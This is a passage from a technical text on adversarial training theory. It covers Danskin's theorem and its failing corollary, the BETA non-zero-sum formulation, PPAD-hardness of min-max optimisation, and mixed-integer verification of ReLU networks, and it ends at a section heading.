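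Let $\Delta^*(\theta)$ be the set of all global maximisers at $\theta$. If the learner moves from $\theta$ in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}\ h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$, and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. The learner can then ignore how the attack will respond, because although a small change in the parameters may well shift the worst attack, that shift has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss. If there are several maximisers, the one whose loss grows fastest in the direction $h$ determines how fast $\phi$ changes in that direction.

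Real adversarial training violates these assumptions in two ways. First, the gradients of networks with ReLU units are discontinuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that the discontinuities occur on a set of measure zero, which training should almost never hit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that covers such networks. It requires only that the loss be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded near any point.

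The second violation is more serious. Both versions need a global maximiser, and PGD may not find one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a case in which a suboptimal attack gives a gradient of zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the global maximum within some smaller region, so the learner makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. That is true when the maximum in that region is unique, but the loss from attacks outside it may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the usual position that the theorem does not strictly apply but the method works well in practice.

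### The corollary that fails

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for the case of several maximisers, which says that a small step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Many later papers relied on this corollary, but Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that it is false, even when the attack is a global maximiser.

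A loss with two parameters is enough to see why. Let the learner choose $(a,b)$ and the adversary choose $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, with loss $a+2db$. The adversary's best choice is the sign of $b$, so the worst-case loss is $a+2|b|$. At $(1,0)$ the term $2db$ vanishes and every $d$ is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns $d=1$. The gradient there is $(1,2)$, and a step of $t$ against it leads to $(1-t,\,-2t)$. The adversary now switches to $d=-1$, and the worst-case loss is

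$$(1-t)+2\cdot 2t=1+3t.$$

The loss goes up for every positive $t$, so a smaller learning rate doesn't help. But the learner could have reduced the loss to $1-t$ by lowering $a$ and leaving $b$ unchanged.

Danskin's formula gives the correct directional derivative here. For $h=(-1,-2)$ the products with the gradients $(1,2d)$ are $-1-4d$, and the largest is 3, at $d=-1$. The proof of the corollary showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and wrongly concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is sound for a smooth function, but at a corner a function can rise in both directions, as $|b|$ does at zero.

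Volkan Cevher's lecture *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* uses an even simpler loss, $x\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. Its worst-case value is $|x|$. At $x=0$, the attack $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, although a step in either direction raises this worst-case value. That refutes the corollary, but the learner is already at the minimum, whereas in the two-parameter example it misses a better direction.

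Exact ties are rare, since in this example they occur only when $b=0$. Near ties cause the same trouble once the learner takes steps of a realistic size. At $(1,\,0.01)$ the attack $d=1$ is the only maximiser and the gradient is $(1,2)$, but a step with $t=0.1$ leads to $(0.9,\,-0.19)$ and raises the worst-case loss from 1.02 to 1.28. In the restart experiments, PGD found many distant attacks with almost the same loss. This finding makes the inner problem look easy, but it also suggests that near ties are common in deep networks, which makes the outer problem look harder.

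A rise in the loss at one step need not prevent training from succeeding. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a form of the theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step against a subgradient moves the parameters closer to every point with a lower loss, even if the step raises the loss. In the example, the step of 0.1 from $(1,0)$ raises the loss to 1.3 but reduces the squared distance to $(0,0)$, where the loss is 0, from 1 to 0.85. For convex problems that have a minimum, the learner can therefore still converge by gradually shrinking its steps, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

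### Danskin's descent direction in practice

The learner can also use the formula to find a direction that lowers the loss. The best $h$ of a given length makes the largest inner product with the maximisers' gradients as low as possible. It points directly away from the shortest weighted average of those gradients. In the example, the shortest weighted average of $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ is $(1,0)$, so the learner should lower $a$ alone. If the shortest average is the zero vector, no direction lowers the loss to first order.

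Latorre and colleagues call their method *Danskin's Descent Direction*, or DDi. It runs several attacks on the same images to approximate the full set of maximisers, and combines their gradients in this way. On CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch), robustness rose faster than with PGD early in training, and training was more stable. For the networks most people use, with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still performed better. They say that current theory cannot explain this.

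When Raina and colleagues applied the method to the film-review classifier, accuracy under the word-substitution attack rose from 20% to 61%, but it fell to 23% after they rescaled the classifier's scores. The apparent gain arose because the algorithm rescales each gradient to a standard length, which made the network extremely overconfident. Ordinary training with the same gradient rescaling reached 53% before the score correction and 21% after it. This test was on text, so it doesn't show that the faster start on CIFAR-10 was also an illusion. Cevher co-wrote both papers, which makes the negative result more credible.

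Raina and colleagues did find a smaller improvement that remained after the correction. If the learner divides the scores by 200 during training, the network has to produce larger differences between the scores of different classes to fit the data. Together with the gradient rescaling, this raised accuracy under the same attack from 21% to 31% and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by one percentage point.

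### The case against the zero-sum form

So far the difficulty has been optimising the robust cross-entropy loss. Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (also the title of Cevher's lecture) that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for the adversary to maximise.

The learner can safely minimise a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on its errors, because lowering the bound limits the errors. The adversary wants to increase the errors, and raising the bound does not necessarily do that.

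Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary has two options. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second produces an error, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. This can't happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the correct class's margin over the other falls.

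Their remedy is to give the players different objectives. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The learner solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big),$$

where each attack satisfies

$$\delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y_i}\ \big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}\big].$$

The adversary looks for the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the correct one. A positive lead means an error, and if even the largest possible lead is negative, no permitted change causes one. Because the scores are continuous, the adversary can use gradient ascent on them directly, without a surrogate. Robey and colleagues run a separate ascent for each wrong class and keep the best result, a procedure they call BETA (best targeted attack). The game is now general-sum, and because the learner moves first,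 it is a Stackelberg game with a two-level structure, like the spam games.

Their claim that the surrogate form voids all guarantees on robustness is too strong. In base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the network makes a mistake, so its exact maximum over the perturbation set is still an upper bound on the worst-case error. The robust hinge loss is useful for linear models for the same reason. Their formulation does give a tighter bound. In the ten-class example, the worst-case error is 1, the zero-sum bound is 3.18 and the two-level bound is 1.03. The criticism is stronger when someone uses the attack to measure robustness, because counting errors at the point of maximum cross-entropy can miss errors elsewhere in the ball. Neither bound holds if gradient ascent misses the maximum.

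When both players use the same loss and the worst attack is unique, Danskin's theorem lets the learner compute the gradient with that attack held fixed. In the new formulation the players' objectives differ, so the full gradient generally contains an extra term for how the attack changes with $\theta$. BETA training omits this term because it computes the attack and then differentiates the loss with the attack held fixed.

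### Results and robust overfitting

In ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the learner first reduces its step size, then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This pattern is called *robust overfitting*. Robey and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of each run on CIFAR-10, using five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks, which could make changes of up to 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that add terms to the loss.

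| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step attacks | 82.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA training loses almost no robustness between the best checkpoint and the last. At the best checkpoint, it leads PGD by less than one percentage point when both are set to ten steps, so a learner who stops early using a validation set gains little robustness by choosing BETA over PGD, though it does gain some clean accuracy. The comparison also favours BETA by allowing it far more computation, since BETA takes ten steps for each of nine wrong classes and PGD takes ten in total.

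Robey and colleagues infer that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because BETA changes the strength and variety of the training attacks as well as the objective, and either of the changes to the attacks could reduce overfitting. Comparing BETA with PGD training that uses the same amount of compute would be a fairer test.

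With 30 steps from a single start, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy on nine leading models were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, which uses four attacks, 100 steps and five restarts. On the strongest model, the estimates were 70.78% and 70.69%. But one of AutoAttack's four attacks, a targeted one, was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine models when it also had 30 steps and one start. Attack designers had already found that aiming at each wrong class works better, and the argument behind BETA explains why.

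Theorists have also asked whether minimising a robust surrogate minimises the robust error, given unlimited data. Han Bao and colleagues claimed in 2020 that no convex surrogate has this property for linear classifiers. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues challenged the claim in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models. Robey and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of BETA to future work.

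### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Worst-case results for smooth min-max problems leave little hope of a guarantee that covers every network. For extremely wide networks, however, the outer problem becomes almost convex. With enough units in each layer and suitable random starting weights $\theta_0$, training can fit the data while moving each weight only slightly. Over such short distances the score is nearly linear in the parameters:

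$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

With a convex loss, the robust risk is then nearly convex in $\theta$, for the same reason as in linear models. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to prove that adversarial training reaches a network whose loss under the training attack is close to the lowest robust loss available near $\theta_0$, and that this lowest loss is close to zero. Their proof requires a width and a running time that grow exponentially with the number of input features, and an activation function that nobody uses in practice. In 2020 Yi Zhang and colleagues reduced the required width and running time to polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks, provided that the training examples are far enough apart.

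These proofs do not show how to compute the attack. The score is almost linear in the parameters but not in the input, and finding the worst attack on a ReLU network remains NP-hard in general. The proofs guarantee that the trained network resists every permitted change only if an oracle supplies the optimal attack at each step. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. The proofs also concern the robust loss on the training examples, which can be far lower than the loss on new ones, as robust overfitting shows. A network whose weights hardly move roughly keeps its initial random features, whereas practical networks owe much of their accuracy to the features they learn.

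Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora removed some of these assumptions for problems with two classes. In their version, which Robey and colleagues describe as similar in spirit to their own, the adversary maximises a reflected loss, $-\log(1+e^{m})$, instead of the usual $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Both expressions rise as the margin falls, so they have the same maximisers. But when the network is confidently right, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the margin is close to 0, while that of the reflected loss is close to $-1$, so the adversary still has a gradient to follow. Mianjy and Arora can therefore prove how many steps PGD needs to find a near-optimal attack. Their results hold for any width and any starting weights, and extend to new data. However, they cover only two-layer networks and data that a linear classifier can separate, and for such data the learner could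 instead train a robust linear model by convex optimisation.

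## Smooth games without convexity

The convergence proofs for very wide networks rely on the outer problem being almost convex. Suppose instead that we know only that the loss is *smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. When the learner has no opponent, smoothness is enough for gradient descent to make progress. If the gradient has length at least $\varepsilon$, a step of size $1/L$ against it lowers the loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2L)$. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ the learner reaches a point where the gradient is shorter than $\varepsilon$.

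This argument fails when there is an adversary, because the learner's steps lower the loss and the adversary's steps raise it. The loss no longer measures progress, and the players may cycle indefinitely. Several papers from 2026 show that no other method can efficiently avoid this problem in the worst case.

### How little a stationary pair guarantees

Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss when the learner plays $\theta$ and the adversary plays $\delta$, each from its own compact convex set. A pair is an *$\varepsilon$-approximate first-order stationary point* if, for all permitted $\theta'$ and $\delta'$,

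$$\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)^\top(\theta'-\theta)\ge-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\delta g(\theta,\delta)^\top(\delta'-\delta)\le\varepsilon .$$

In other words, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any permitted move, judging by the slopes at the current pair. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, call this notion very weak because every local saddle point satisfies it.

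A stationary pair always exists, although a saddle point may not. If both players take a gradient step at the same time and then return to the nearest permitted point, the resulting pair depends continuously on the starting pair. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this update leaves some pair unchanged, and that pair is stationary.

A game with one variable per player shows how little this guarantees. Let $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta+\delta^2$, with both variables between $-1$ and $1$. The worst attack is always $1$ or $-1$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|+1$ and the learner's best choice is $\theta=0$. But the game has these exact stationary pairs:

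| Stationary pair $(\theta,\delta)$ | Loss at the pair | Worst-case loss for this $\theta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(0,\,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,\,1)$ and $(1,\,-1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| $(-1,\,1/2)$ and $(1,\,-1/2)$ | $-1/4$ | 2 |

At $(0,0)$ the adversary has picked its least damaging option. At $(-1,1)$ neither player can gain from a small move, so the pair is a local equilibrium, but the adversary could raise the loss from 0 to 2 by jumping to $\delta=-1$. The min-max solution paired with a worst attack, $(0,1)$, isn't stationary, because the learner would lower $\theta$ if the attack stayed fixed.

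### Three regimes

The amount of computation needed to solve a smooth game depends on which player's problem is well behaved. In the table, $d$ is the number of variables per player.

| Shape of the loss | What an algorithm can find | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex in $\theta$, concave in $\delta$ | A nearly optimal global solution | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Nonconvex in $\theta$, concave in $\delta$ | A local solution | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
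| Nonconvex in $\theta$, nonconcave in $\delta$ | A stationary pair | Exponential in the worst case |

In the convex-concave regime, each extra digit of accuracy adds a roughly constant amount of work, whereas work that scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$ grows a hundredfold with each digit. Such growth is unavoidable in the nonconvex-concave regime, because it includes ordinary nonconvex minimisation as the special case where the adversary's move has no effect. The regime remains tractable because every local maximum of the adversary's problem is global. Sinha and colleagues put their game in this regime by making the transport penalty large enough.

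Finding a stationary pair takes the same amount of computation when the players' roles are exchanged, with the loss convex in $\theta$ and nonconcave in $\delta$. The small game above is of this kind, so a stationary pair can be easy to find and still be useless to the learner.

### Hardness when a solution always exists

NP-hardness is poorly suited to the third regime because a stationary pair always exists, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Complexity theorists instead classify such search problems by the type of argument that guarantees a solution.

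The class *PPAD* is based on an argument about paths in a directed graph with $2^N$ nodes, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Two small circuits compute the successor and predecessor of any node. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, because the path can't run forever in a finite graph and can't rejoin itself without giving some node two incoming edges. An algorithm can follow the path, but for $N=100$ that may take about $10^{30}$ steps.

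A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for this path problem, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to PPAD. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game given as a table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Assuming that none exists is somewhat stronger than assuming that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would be solvable in polynomial time.

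In *CLS* (continuous local search), each node also carries a number that increases along every path, so a solver can measure its progress. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS is the overlap between PPAD and PLS, a class whose problems have solutions because a series of improvements must eventually stop. They also showed that finding a highly accurate stationary point of a single smooth function is CLS-complete. The function's value measures progress there, but a min-max problem generally has no equivalent measure. Researchers believe that CLS is strictly smaller than PPAD, which would make PPAD-hardness stronger evidence of difficulty.

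### From coupled to independent constraints

In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that finding approximate stationary pairs is PPAD-hard when the players' constraints are *coupled*, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may do. They also proved that any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $d$ or $1/\varepsilon$, where each query returns the loss or its gradient at one pair.

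The proof depended on the coupling. Constructions of this kind use a loss like $F(\theta)^\top(\theta-\delta)$ and constrain $\theta$ and $\delta$ to stay close, so both gradients are approximately $F$, up to sign, and a stationary pair solves a known hard problem about $F$. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the 2021 result holds even when the loss is concave in $\delta$, a case that is tractable when the constraints are independent.

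In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed the coupling by letting each player choose any point in its own cube $[0,1]^d$. They proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard, even if $1/\varepsilon$ and the bounds on the loss, its slope and its curvature grow only polynomially with $d$. So unless PPAD equals P, no algorithm can find a stationary pair in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

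### How a circuit fits inside a smooth function

The proof starts from a circuit whose wires may form loops. Each wire carries 0, 1 or "undecided", and the task is to find values consistent with every gate. One kind of gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The other kind copies an input of 0 or 1 to two outputs and, if the input is undecided, makes at least one output 0 or 1. A consistent assignment always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

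The construction gives each wire $q$ a variable $a_q$ for the adversary and a variable $b_q$ for the learner. The wire carries 1 if the two are far apart and 0 if they are close. A smooth step function reads the wires that enter a gate and computes the signal $s_q$ that the outgoing wire should carry. In a first attempt, the loss contains the term

$$s_q\,(a_q+b_q).$$

If $s_q=1$, the adversary raises $a_q$ to 1 and the learner lowers $b_q$ to 0, so the two are far apart, as they should be. If $s_q=0$, this term has no effect.

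The difficulty is that $a_q$ and $b_q$ also feed into later gates, so each player has a reason to distort a wire to influence the signals downstream. The resulting disturbance to the slopes acts like an extra term $\Delta_q(a_q-b_q)^2$ in the loss. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each wire many copies of the pair and add $M_i(a_{q,i}-b_{q,i})^2$ to the $i$-th copy, with $M_i$ spread over a grid from negative to positive. In some copies, $M_i$ nearly cancels $\Delta_q$. In the others, the learner closes the gap between $a_{q,i}$ and $b_{q,i}$ if $M_i+\Delta_q$ is clearly positive, and the adversary closes it if $M_i+\Delta_q$ is clearly negative, so those copies contribute little to the distance.

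For this to work, $\Delta_q$ must grow more slowly than the range of the grid as the number of copies increases. Bernasconi and Castiglioni ensure this by replacing $a_q+b_q$ with an expression that vanishes when the two players' variables agree. But a fixed-point argument shows that the players can then always settle on equal values, even when the wire should carry 1. Since these unwanted solutions cannot be removed, the reduction makes them hard to find by building a second PPAD-hard problem into the replacement expression. Every stationary pair then yields either a consistent assignment for the circuit or a solution to the second problem. An efficient way to find stationary pairs would therefore solve one of two PPAD-hard problems, and solving either is enough to establish hardness.

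### Stronger bounds and simpler games

This result assumes that PPAD differs from P. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues removed that assumption by adding a gate whose rule the algorithm can learn only through queries. For losses between $-1$ and $1$ whose values and gradients change by at most the distance moved, they proved that any algorithm needs at least $2^{d^c}$ queries in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$, once $\varepsilon$ is as small as a certain inverse power of $d$. The bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries, and even if each query returns derivatives up to any fixed order.

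The sizes in the construction give a $c$ of roughly $1/36$, and a million to the power $1/36$ is only about 1.5. So the theorem rules out a general polynomial method but gives no useful lower bound on the number of queries needed for a game with a million variables. It also leaves open whether, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, an algorithm exists that needs only $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ queries.

Two independent papers from June show that ordinary functions can be hard too, not only strange ones built from circuits. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Their proof first replaces the smooth step functions with extra variables and terms of very different sizes, so that the smaller terms cannot interfere with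 the variable values set by the larger ones. This gives a polynomial of degree 3, which further variables reduce to degree 2. No query bound like the one from May can hold for quadratics, because an algorithm can work out all the coefficients from a number of queries proportional to $d^2$, so the difficulty lies in the computation after the queries.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, reach the same conclusion by proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games between two teams of two players. Teammates share a goal but randomise separately. If one teammate picks an option with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, both pick it with probability $pq$, which is neither convex nor concave. If teammates could randomise jointly, a linear programme would solve the game. A defender who combines several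 randomised components may therefore make the game much harder to solve by randomising each one independently.

In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, considered the smallest possible game, with one variable per player. This game can't be hard in the same sense, because checking a grid of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs finds a stationary one. They asked whether an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They proved that the problem is CLS-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. They also proved that any deterministic algorithm that learns about the loss only through queries must make a number of queries at least proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

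For $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, this is on the order of a million queries. A single player minimising a smooth function of one variable can find a stationary point of that accuracy with about 40 queries, by repeatedly halving an interval in which the slope changes sign. Adding an adversary who controls just one variable makes this method impossible.

### What the theorems say about adversarial learning

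The perturbation set for an input doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the constraints in adversarial learning are independent. The 2021 theorem therefore did not cover this class of problem, but the 2026 theorems do. They rule out any efficient method that is guaranteed to work for every smooth game, including methods in which the adversary takes many gradient steps for each step by the learner. Any proof that adversarial training converges efficiently must therefore use some further property of the network, the data or the loss.

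Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove that some smooth games are hard, and they present this hardness as a fundamental reason why adversarial systems are so difficult to train in practice. Their theorem doesn't establish that explanation, because nobody has shown that the loss of any trained network gives one of these hard games. The robust risk also has a special form, an average over examples in which the same parameters face a separate attack on each input, and the theorems do not show that a standard network can encode the hard circuits in this form. Finally, the high-dimensional results need $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the game grows, whereas practitioners usually stop at a moderate accuracy.

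The learner ultimately wants a low worst-case loss, which a stationary pair does not guarantee. In the small game, $\theta=-1$ and $\delta=1$ form a stationary pair, yet the worst-case loss at $\theta=-1$ is the highest possible. The hardness theorems show that even finding a stationary pair can be intractable, but finding one would not by itself make a model robust.

### If the learner can compute the worst attack

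A learner who can solve the inner problem exactly can minimise the worst-case loss $\varphi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ directly, without searching for a pair $(\theta,\delta)$. In the small game, an exact attack on $\theta=-1$ is $\delta=-1$. The slope in $\theta$ is then $-1$, so the learner moves towards the optimum at 0. Gradient ascent from a random starting point ends at the wrong peak, $\delta=1$, a quarter of the time, and the learner then stays at $\theta=-1$.

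The remaining obstacle is that $\varphi$ can have corners, where a step against the gradient at a worst attack may increase $\varphi$, as in the counterexample to the corollary of Danskin's theorem. But smoothness limits the kinds of corners $\varphi$ can have. For each fixed $\delta$, adding $\frac L2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss makes it convex in $\theta$. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so $\varphi(\theta)+\frac L2\|\theta\|^2$ is convex too. The worst-case loss can therefore have a corner like that of $|\theta|$, but not like that of $-|\theta|$.

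This makes it possible to measure progress again, using a smoothed version of the worst-case loss,

$$\psi(\theta)=\min_z\big\{\varphi(z)+L\|z-\theta\|^2\big\}.$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the point $z$ that attains this minimum and $D$ its distance from $\theta$. Suppose that the attack's loss falls short of the maximum by at most $\eta$, that gradients have length at most $G$, and that the learner takes a step of size $s$. Its new parameters $\theta^+$ then satisfy

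$$\psi(\theta^+)\ \le\ \psi(\theta)-sL^2D^2+s^2LG^2+2sL\eta .$$

This follows from keeping $z=\hat\theta$ in the definition of $\psi(\theta^+)$ and using the convexity above to bound the slope towards $\hat\theta$. With an exact attack ($\eta=0$) and a small enough step, $\psi$ falls whenever $D$ is not small, even if $\varphi$ rises. When $D$ is small, the learner is close to a point where $\varphi$ is nearly stationary, because the shortest generalised slope at $\hat\theta$ has length at most $2LD$.

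Summing the inequality over all steps shows that the learner needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ to bring this slope below $\varepsilon$. Halving the slope takes 16 times as many steps, which is slow but polynomial. Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan analysed gradient descent with such an inner solver in 2020. An attack that always comes within $\eta$ of the maximum also works, but it can leave a slope of up to about $\sqrt{8L\eta}$.

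This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the learner is given the worst attack, and finding it may itself be NP-hard. Concavity is one way to make that attack easy to compute. Kalavasis and colleagues note that work on the nonconvex-concave regime essentially looks for stationary points of $\varphi$, which is possible because the inner maximisation is easy. The argument above doesn't use concavity directly, so any other method of computing the worst attack would give the same guarantee, which is still only local.

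### What architecture can restore

Some nonconvex games are convex-concave underneath. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games in which each player trains a neural network and the loss depends on the weights only through the networks' outputs, $F$ and $G$. It has the form

$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_3$ are smooth and strongly convex, and $I_2$ is linear in each output separately. In terms of the outputs, this is an easy game. In terms of the weights, it can be highly nonconvex.

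Training can get stuck where small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the outputs. Suppose a player's output is the product $w_1w_2$ of two weights and its loss is $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The loss is convex in the output, but at $w_1=w_2=0$ both derivatives vanish although the loss is $1/2$ and could be 0. Elsewhere the gradient is zero only when the loss is zero. Convergence proofs need a stronger version of this property, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so every stationary point is optimal.

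Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that wide networks satisfy a two-player version of this condition with high probability. Their networks have two layers and a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU, and start from suitably scaled Gaussian random weights. The players take turns making one gradient step each, because simultaneous steps can diverge even in games of this type. The proof also bounds the total distance the weights travel, to show that they stay in the region around their starting values where the condition holds.

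Under these assumptions, the players reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The guarantee is global, but it requires a hidden layer of width on the order of $\mu^2n^3/d_{\text{in}}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d_{\text{in}}$ the number of inputs and $\mu$ the strength of the convexity. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels, $n^3/d_{\text{in}}$ is about 1.3 million. Comparable results for ordinary training need a width that grows only in proportion to $n$.

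Although they name adversarial training among the applications, this theorem does not cover the usual version, in which the adversary changes the input to the learner's own network. The attack then passes through the same nonlinear layers as the data instead of entering the loss linearly alongside the learner's output. A second theorem covers players who choose inputs, and guarantees an approximate equilibrium after roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor. But the networks in that game are fixed and have random weights, so the theorem does not apply to attacks on a network that the learner is training.

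Other conditions can make stationary pairs easy to find. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, give a method that needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as for minimisation without an adversary. It requires a compactness condition and a regularity condition near the adversary's approximate stationary points. Without constraints, the regularity condition holds if the matrix of second derivatives in $\delta$ stays bounded away from singular near those points. The adversary's stationary points don't have to be even local maxima, so the result applies widely, but the method may stop at a pair like $(0,0)$ in the small game, where the adversary has chosen its weakest attack.

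## ReLU networks: computing the worst attack exactly

Given enough time, an algorithm can find the worst attack exactly for ReLU networks, the most common kind of deep network. Each ReLU unit is either inactive and outputs zero, or active and outputs its input. For each pattern of active and inactive units, the network's scores are linear in its input, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides. If the perturbation set is a ball in the maximum norm, finding the worst attack within one region is a linear programme.

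*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a network without ReLUs would need only linear programmes, which take polynomial time. But $n$ ReLU units have up to $2^n$ activation patterns, and an exact method has to account for all of them.

To keep the objective linear, the adversary maximises the lead of each wrong class separately, as in BETA training. The input has a certificate if every maximum is negative. Programs that search for these certificates are called *verifiers*.

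### One binary variable per undecided unit

Let $a$ be the input to a unit and $z=\max(0,a)$ its output. Suppose $a$ stays between known bounds $l$ and $u$ over the whole perturbation set. The simplest way to get such bounds is interval arithmetic, which goes through the network layer by layer. For each unit, it sets every incoming value to the end of its range that minimises $a$ to get $l$, and to the end that maximises $a$ to get $u$.

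If $l\ge0$, the unit is always active and $z=a$. If $u\le0$, it is always inactive and $z=0$. Only a unit with $l<0<u$, called *unstable*, needs a binary variable $s$:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le us,\qquad z\le a-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $z=a$ and $a\ge0$ when $s=1$, and $z=0$ and $a\le0$ when $s=0$. Writing every unit this way gives a *mixed-integer programme*, in which only some variables must be whole numbers. It has one binary variable per unstable unit, so tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ can shrink the problem before the search begins.

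Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, in which the wrong class leads the correct one by

$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x)-0.5.$$

At $x=1$ the wrong class's lead is $-1.5$, so the network classifies the input correctly. An adversary with radius 2 can move $x$ anywhere between $-1$ and 3. The first unit's input then ranges from $-1$ to 3 and the second's from $-2$ to 6, so both units are unstable and the programme has two binary variables. Both units switch at $x=0$, so the two patterns with exactly one active unit can occur only there. When both units are inactive, the lead is $-0.5$. When both are active, $x$ is at least 0 and the lead is $-x-0.5$, which is at most $-0.5$. The worst attack therefore gives a lead of $-0.5$, which is still negative, so the input is certified as robust at radius 2.

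### Why no fast method works for every network

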